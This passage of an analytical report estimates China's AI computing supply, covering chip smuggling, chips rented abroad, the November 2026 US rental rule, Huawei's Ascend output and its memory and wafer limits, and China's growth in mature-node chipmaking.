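The agreement with the first count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% comes from conversations and common opinion. The analyst considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of all chips that are working at a given moment, only the number of working chips should be divided by it. That number averages about 271,000 H100e over a year, which gives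 a total of about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

Chinese officials put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, but the report does not give the bit length of the operations. If they are 16-bit, the total is about 2.6 million H100e, and if they are 8-bit, it is 1.3 million. The figure presumably excludes chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's April count without rentals was 1.8 million H100e, so the two are at least compatible, though they are for dates several months apart.

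### How much compute do smugglers bring in?

Most estimates of smuggling are based on one from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk counted each of these chips as one H100, which probably overstated their computing power, because CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e, which it had raised by 30% from 240,000 after learning of an American criminal case involving the server maker Supermicro.

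Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from a database of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. The smallest case involved a student with six chips. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

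The larger case involves Supermicro. American prosecutors allege that employees of the company sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed most of the servers containing them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates this at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025, so the higher figure depends on the indictment's more general statements.

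The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less direct. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e, because most seem to be Blackwells. They may have gone to China or somewhere else. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that American authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation of the company. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month. The allegations against Supermicro's employees and Megaspeed remain unproven.

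Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing ones. It then took off about 20% for errors in the reports and divided by the share of smuggling that it expected journalists and prosecutors to discover. A rough version of the calculation takes the midpoint for each of the two large cases, which leaves about 191,000 H100e across all twelve:

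191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a somewhat lower figure of 530,000 H100e. The 0.25 in the rough calculation is Epoch AI's central guess for the detection rate, based on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, but Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. An 80% detection rate would give 191,000 H100e, and a 10% rate would give 1.5 million. Epoch AI's published range for this method is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

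As a check, Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the Chinese side. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by each dealer's likely sales, which ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, then added an estimate for companies that arrange their own imports. The total was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

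Epoch AI then averaged the two results, giving more weight to the database of cases. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. But some cases appear in both, and Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers whom reporters interviewed, so the published range is probably somewhat too narrow.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips that had probably reached Chinese users. It identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as one route.

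Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 partly because they make different assumptions about which chips are smuggled. Their estimates of the number of chips differ by only about a quarter, but Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

Chip smuggling into China may have slowed. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export the chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But smugglers may have moved to other routes, which these figures would not cover.

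### Why the shares differ

Later estimates of rented chips' share of China's compute are lower than ChinaTalk's 36%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that foreign data centres supply roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk lowered its own estimate to about a fifth in November, using a new model.

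| Estimate | Total (H100e) | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 36% | 16% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly 25% | About 20% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About 20% | Not given |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | Not given | About 30% | Not given |

IFP's total comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study. The implied total for November is ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute, about 1.2 million H100e, divided by its share of one-fifth.

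The estimates differ much less on the amount of rented compute than on its share of the total. ChinaTalk estimated 1.03 million H100e of rented compute in April and 1.2 million in November, and IFP projected about 1 million for the end of 2026. For all other compute, the estimates rise from 1.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's April estimate to 3.6 million in IFP's study and nearly 5 million in ChinaTalk's November estimate. Some of that increase is real, since Chinese factories kept making chips and smugglers kept bringing them in. But part of it probably reflects different methods, because China would otherwise have had to add about 3 million H100e in seven months without the legal imports that many people expected.

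According to one forecast, H200s would supply about 60% of the compute in the chips China acquired in 2026, and Huawei chips another 25%. Beijing's import block then kept most H200s out. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add more compute than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's April count.

The agreement on rented compute may also be partly a coincidence. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e added in the first ten months of 2026 at data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. If the April estimate had been right, the November figure should probably have risen by more than 170,000. Either the April figure was too high, or ChinaTalk now leaves out some rentals it included then.

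Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, but its total leaves out rented chips. If rented chips are also left out of ChinaTalk's April figures, the smuggled share is 25%. According to ServerNews, IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. ChinaTalk's April figures imply that the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China, but they cover compute for all purposes and are for an earlier date.

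### What a count in H100e leaves out

All these totals measure arithmetic speed, so they undervalue the H20 as a chip for inference. China's 1.5 million H20s make up only about 8% of ChinaTalk's April total. Converting them by memory speed instead (4.0 terabytes a second, against the H100's 3.35) gives a very different figure:

1,495,352 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.79 million

That is eight times their H100e figure, though the comparison is too generous for work such as processing long prompts or serving many users at once. Still, China probably had far more computing power for inference than the April total indicates, and the total overstates its supply of chips that could be used to train a frontier model.

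The unit also counts a chip in a cluster of 20,000 the same as one in a university basement. Smugglers often sell a few hundred chips at a time, far fewer than a large training run needs. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and nobody seems to know how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk counted every chip sold, without subtracting those that have worn out.

Companies have built several large clusters in China with smuggled chips, including Blackwells, but people in the industry say these clusters fall far short of what training requires, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

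### How much of the supply does the November 2026 rule expose?

The November rule requires licences for large rentals outside the United States, which puts most of China's rented compute at risk. That compute is about 20% to 30% of the total supply, taking ChinaTalk's newer estimate and Hutong's as the ends of the range. It amounts to about 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

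Chinese developers depend more on rented compute for frontier training. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the compute available to them for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. They could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

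These figures are upper limits on what the rule could take away. BIS may grant licences to existing operators, and the exemption for recommender systems could cover a lot of capacity if BIS interprets it broadly. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. But three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so BIS could cover most of the known rentals by monitoring a few sites. An analyst at SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese developers, according to Hindustan Times.

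Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, considers Moonshot and Alibaba especially dependent on data centres abroad.

The rule may take more from China's future compute growth than from the compute it already uses. Before the rule, IFP expected China's total compute to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, and its rented compute to rise from about 1 million to 2.8 million. Rentals would have supplied about 43% of the increase. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s of their own for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use outside China, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk.

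## Can China make enough advanced AI chips itself?

By ChinaTalk's April count, Chinese-made chips supplied about a third of China's compute, and the new limits on rentals make them more important. The United States cannot stop a Chinese factory from selling chips to a Chinese company, but it can restrict the machines and memory that the factory needs.

Many of the Ascend chips Huawei has sold contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei's 2025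 output is a poor guide to what Chinese suppliers can make alone.

### The machines and who may sell them

A factory builds logic dies in dozens of layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. For a typical layer, a deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines inspect the result. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, and a packaging plant joins the good ones to memory.

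According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the big foreign toolmakers, including ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, though they may be slower and Chinese firms could not replace all the foreign ones quickly. Foreign lithography machines are much harder to replace. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that no Chinese company makes an equivalent of ASML's better DUV machines for volume production.

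US rules cover EUV and advanced DUV lithography, along with advanced deposition, etching and inspection machines. But many of the restrictions apply only to certain Chinese companies or to factories that make advanced chips. Other Chinese factories can still buy the equipment, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The committee gives the example of Huali Microelectronics, which is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai and was under no specific American or allied restriction. A factory may already have all the machines it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced.

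The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing rules, which cover ASML's better DUV machines and about two dozen types of Japanese equipment. These rules are looser than the American ones in some respects, most of all on maintenance. American toolmakers may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, and both keep staff at their customers' factories to replace parts and recalibrate the machines.

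The Match Act, which congressional leaders have attached to the annual defence bill, is meant to close these gaps. The version introduced in April 2026 would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, to anyone in China. It would also restrict all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States applied its own to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. Eastland reports that negotiators have since softened the ban on maintenance, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines.

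Some experts think China's advanced chipmaking machines would stop working within a year without foreign maintenance. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could change employers. Spare parts are a bigger problem. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and they usually come from an ASML subsidiary and a Japanese company, although a Beijing firm might be able to supply them instead. Chinese factories have already upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. The existing lines would therefore probably run less well rather than stop. The ban on new machines may matter more, because SMIC needs them to expand.

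### Printing fine circuits without EUV

The best DUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. The finest wires on SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*, a Czech account of an analysis of a Huawei phone chip. SMIC achieves this spacing by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, so that the lines of one fall into the gaps of another. Two passes would only reduce the spacing to about 40 nanometres, so SMIC probably needs at least four. That would make this step take at least four times as long for each wafer, and each additional pass could misalign the pattern.

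SMIC's N+3 process, which some analysts class as 7-nanometre and others as 5-nanometre, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI compares this with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that N+3 also remains well behind foreign processes in efficiency.

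According to the Asia Society, SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and its yield, the share of dies that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. If that premium is per wafer, each working die costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC.

Low yields are especially costly for AI chips because their dies are large. In a simple model where defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of good dies is:

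yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. The yield would fall to 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and to 12% for 800-square-millimetre dies, which are close to the largest that a factory can print.

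Huawei used two dies of about 400 square millimetres in its new Ascend 950, probably for this reason. The chip is easier to make but has less arithmetic performance than the 910C it replaces.

### Wafers or memory?

A manufacturer's output of finished AI chips is the smaller of two quantities:

- chips for which it has logic = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip
- chips for which it has memory = usable HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

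Suppose that a foundry processes 10,000 wafers in a month. Each holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, 35% of them work, and every chip needs two:

10,000 × 140 × 0.35 ÷ 2 = 245,000 chips

Suppose also that a memory company makes 2 million HBM stacks, of which 20% are usable, and that every chip needs four:

2,000,000 × 0.20 ÷ 4 = 100,000 chips

| Case | Enough logic for | Enough memory for | Finished chips |
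|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 245,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 490,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Memory yield of 40% | 245,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Memory yield of 70% | 245,000 | 350,000 | 245,000 |

Doubling the number of logic wafers only adds unused dies, because memory limits chip output. Doubling the memory yield doubles output, but at a memory yield of 70%, logic becomes the limit.

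Huawei's position seems to resemble the first row. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by McGuire, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Epoch AI now puts the number of finished chips for 2025 at 800,000, so stockpiled and smuggled memory was apparently enough for far more chips than SemiAnalysis expected.

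SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 wafers a month. With the die size and yield from the example above, that would be enough for nearly 6 million chips a year, about four times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The 35% yield is only an illustration, but wafer supply would limit production only if the real yield were below about 9%.

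Some chip designers, however, are short of wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than any weakness in Chinese chip design. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive said the company can't fully meet demand, but that he attributed most of the recent surge to other kinds of chips, such as those that manage power. Huawei may well have enough wafers while smaller designers wait.

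CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has to relieve the memory shortage. It has begun making HBM3, which Korean manufacturers first shipped in 2022, but only about a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. HBM is difficult to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. In an eight-layer stack where every layer must work, a 20% yield means that each layer succeeds about 82% of the time, and a 70% yield requires about 96%.

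CXMT is also starting limited production of the next generation, HBM3E, with yields of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3. A company would normally wait for better yields, but CXMT's customers have few alternatives. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the usual price, and Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers have raised their prices by 20% to 50%.

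### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR this year. Hindustan Times reports that this falls far short of demand. Including other models, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, based on the memory available for each:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably a slower type than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
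| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about a sixth of these chips would have Chinese-made HBM. The estimates for smuggled memory are speculative because Epoch AI derived them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Sources also disagree about the memory in the 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes it as HBM designed by Huawei and supplied by an unnamed company, but also finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph of the chip and from its memory speed of only 1.6 terabytes a second that Huawei used something closer to the memory in phones. This seems more likely, because otherwise an unknown company would be supplying more HBM than all other Chinese manufacturers combined. It would also explain why Huawei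 sells the 950PR for processing prompts, the part of inference that depends least on memory speed. The 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of 2026, has the same logic dies but reads memory at 4 terabytes a second.

Both versions perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100 from 2022. On 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for inference, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either. The 950DT compares much better on memory, which is half as fast as the B300's, and the chip costs perhaps half as much.

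With each 950 counted as 0.505 H100e and each 910C as 0.79, Huawei's production in 2026 comes to:

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100e

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100e this year, about 26 times as much.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2025) had expected Huawei to make even less. Its estimates for 2026, as cited in Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), were 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei, or about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million from the United States, including chips made abroad for American companies. Epoch AI's figures are higher, because its 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal about 159,000 B300s (at 6.75 per B300) before adding any 910Cs. The gap between the two estimates is large relative to Huawei's output but changes little in the comparison with the United States.

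### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system has 72 chips in one rack. A larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s. In 4-bit arithmetic, it would have about as much computing power as 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 racks.

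Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in the connections between chips. All the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't manage this with 8,192 chips, so it groups them in levels, and data for a distant chip must share links with other chips' traffic. The larger system works well if the software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. That is easier for some AI models than for others, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much speed the system loses.

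Linking more chips also takes more electricity. Matching one B300 requires nearly seven Ascend 950s. Even if each drew only half as much power as a B300, together they would use more than three times as much, and the extra switches and optical links would need power too. The gap will probably grow, since Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for Rubin as for the Blackwell generation.

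China can probably supply the electricity, since McGuire considers it equal or superior to the United States in power generation. But linking chips together does not increase the number China can make. Even on McGuire's most generous assumptions about production, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks. Huawei has put many of its newest chips into one of China's largest data centres, in Horinger County in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, according to Hindustan Times.

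### Training on Ascend chips

Chinese developers already run finished models on Ascend chips, but they have had trouble training new ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* described a similar failure in January 2026. DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies for its next flagship, probably the model it released as V4, and found the results inadequate. It then used Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled, for some of the training.

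Part of the problem is software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has improved through years of corrections from developers who pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits. CANN, Huawei's equivalent, is much less mature, so programs use less of the theoretical speed of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire, though its specifications suggest nearly 80%. The export controls give developers a reason to use CANN, which should improve as more of them do.

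In June 2026, a team led by Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters. Post-training refines a model after its initial training on a huge body of text, and usually takes far less compute, so the project did not show that Ascend chips can handle the most demanding stage. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

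DeepSeek's next model, V5, will be a better test. In early November, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek planned to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950. Later that month, people familiar with the work told reporters that training on Ascend chips was already under way, according to Hindustan Times. They may have been referring to early runs before the main one.

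If V5 succeeds, Chinese developers will have a way to train frontier models without Nvidia chips, though not all of them could do so at once. A cluster of 50,000 H100e would take about 6% of Huawei's output this year, so Huawei could equip a few such projects if it or Beijing gave them priority over other customers.

### Market share and the forecasts to 2030

The investment bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. McGuire's analysis seems less favorable to China's chipmakers. He expected Huawei's computing output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 800,000, 2 million and 4 million chips in those years, which he considered very aggressive figures. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches the 800,000 chips McGuire assumed, but its estimate for 2026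 is below 2 million. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's computing output at just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026.

Both forecasts can be right, because UBS is measuring a share of what China buys and McGuire is comparing Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. Chinese manufacturers can gain market share simply because foreign chips disappear. Suppose that China buys 100 units of compute in 2025, 40 of them domestic. If domestic supply stays at 40 and foreign supply falls from 60 to 5, the domestic share is:

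40 ÷ (40 + 5) ≈ 89%

China would then have less than half as much new compute as before. Even if domestic output tripled to 120 units and foreign supply fell to 13, making the domestic share 90%, China's new compute would grow by only a third over three years. By comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028. The domestic share can also rise for reasons unrelated to output, such as Beijing's block on H200 imports or, if UBS is measuring spending, the higher prices of Chinese chips.

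The Institute for Progress expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. The size of the shortfall will depend largely on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make chips equivalent to around 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of HBM would raise this to about 11%, but would cost more than $40 billion. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding, which should ease the shortage by 2028. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM would shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028, counting only Huawei chips with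 Chinese HBM.

Huawei plans to compensate for its weaker chips by stacking logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Chinese packaging companies are experienced, and export controls don't cover most of the machines for joining two layers. Huawei has started with small phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Stacking large dies will be much harder. At the defect rate in the earlier example, only about 1% of stacks made from two untested 800-square-millimetre dies would work, so Huawei will need either much better yields or smaller dies.

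Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least twice the compute China is thought to have today from all sources.

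## Why has Chinese chip production grown mainly in older technology?

The AI chips that Huawei struggles to make are a small part of what Chinese factories produce. Most of those factories use older manufacturing processes, known as mature nodes, and they have expanded much faster than their foreign competitors. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025), China's share of global mature-node capacity rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Chinese capacity grew from 1.2 million to 3.0 million wafers a month over those years, or 12.1% a year, while world demand for such chips grew 2.9% a year.

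Newer estimates are slightly higher. The research firm TrendForce put China's share at 34% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). For chips of 22 to 40 nanometres, the China head of the industry group SEMI expects the country's share to be 37% in 2026 and 42% by 2028, according to Reuters' *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (2026).

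CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts China's share at about half, which seems too high for today and may come from a forecast. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024) cites a US government projection that China will have about half of the world's capacity for older logic chips by 2029. The Semiconductor Industry Association also gives a figure of "almost half", but for China's expected share of new capacity.

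SMIC's results show how full the Chinese factories now are. The figures for 2026 come from 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's latest results:

| SMIC | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly capacity (eight-inch equivalents) | 1.02 million wafers | 1.12 million wafers |
| Share of capacity in use | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Revenue | $2.38 billion | $3.19 billion |
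| Wafer revenue from industry and carmakers | 11.9% | 19.3% |
| Wafer revenue from smartphones | 21.5% | 14.3% |

SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) counts each twelve-inch wafer as 2.25 eight-inch wafers, so the company's capacity equals about 496,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. The 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026 would be about 12% of that total, if SMIC's figure includes all of those lines.

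China is still pursuing advanced chips as well as older ones. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in both 2026 and 2027, while SMIC's total capacity grew by about 9% in the year to September. But the advanced lines started from almost nothing. SEMI forecast global advanced capacity of 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026. If those are 12-inch wafers, SMIC has about 5% of the world's advanced capacity, while China has more than a third of its mature capacity.

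### Machines, money and customers

The growth began long before the American controls of October 2022. China's share rose by two percentage points from 2015 to 2017, then by three, four and five points in the next three two-year periods, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nine of those fourteen points came before 2022. Chip factories also take years to plan and build, so much of the capacity that opened in 2023 must have been decided on before the controls.

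Beijing wanted chip production to grow, and plans from 2014 called for domestic production to meet 80% of China's demand for chips by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in the same year. Its three rounds were worth 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) in 2014, 204 billion ($29 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The first round funded companies including SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura.

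The three rounds total about $98 billion, less than three times what China spent on foreign chipmaking machines and services in 2024. Much of the money for new factories must therefore have come from elsewhere, including local governments, banks and the chipmakers' own sales. The Congressional Research Service puts all announced state funding at more than $150 billion. Chinese foundries need outside funding to sustain their investment, which has averaged 112% of their revenue, against 33% for foundries elsewhere, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

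State funding also favours older technology. Wang explains that local officials change posts every three to five years and prefer investments that show measurable progress before their next review. A 28-nanometre factory uses proven methods and can plausibly be running by then, while an attempt at 5 nanometres without EUV may have made no measurable progress.

Chinese companies could also keep buying most of the machines they needed for older nodes, which made those nodes the safer investment after 2022. In March 2023, SEMI expected the export controls to lead China to focus government investment on mature technology, Chen reported in the trade publication JW Insights. The controls probably pushed some extra money into older nodes, but they can't explain the trend because it was already seven years old.

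Domestic customers gave the factories a reason to expand even when world demand was growing slowly. The trade magazine Bits&Chips points out that the pandemic chip shortages showed how much manufacturers depend on cheap components. CSIS says Chinese buyers now choose domestic chips partly because they fear new export controls. SMIC reports sharply higher demand for local production from makers of car electronics and industrial equipment, and its revenue from these customers more than doubled in a year. Chinese chips met only about 30% of domestic consumption in 2025, according to CSIS, so the factories had plenty of imports to replace.

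The comparison with world demand therefore does not prove that China has built too many factories. In 2024, CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* found that experts disagreed on the question, and SMIC's chief executive was worried about oversupply. Two years later, SMIC is running at 97% of capacity and raising prices, partly because of AI.

State money and domestic demand best explain why the growth started. It could continue after 2022 more at mature nodes than at advanced ones because chipmakers had more legal access to the machines used for mature nodes.

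### What older chips do for AI

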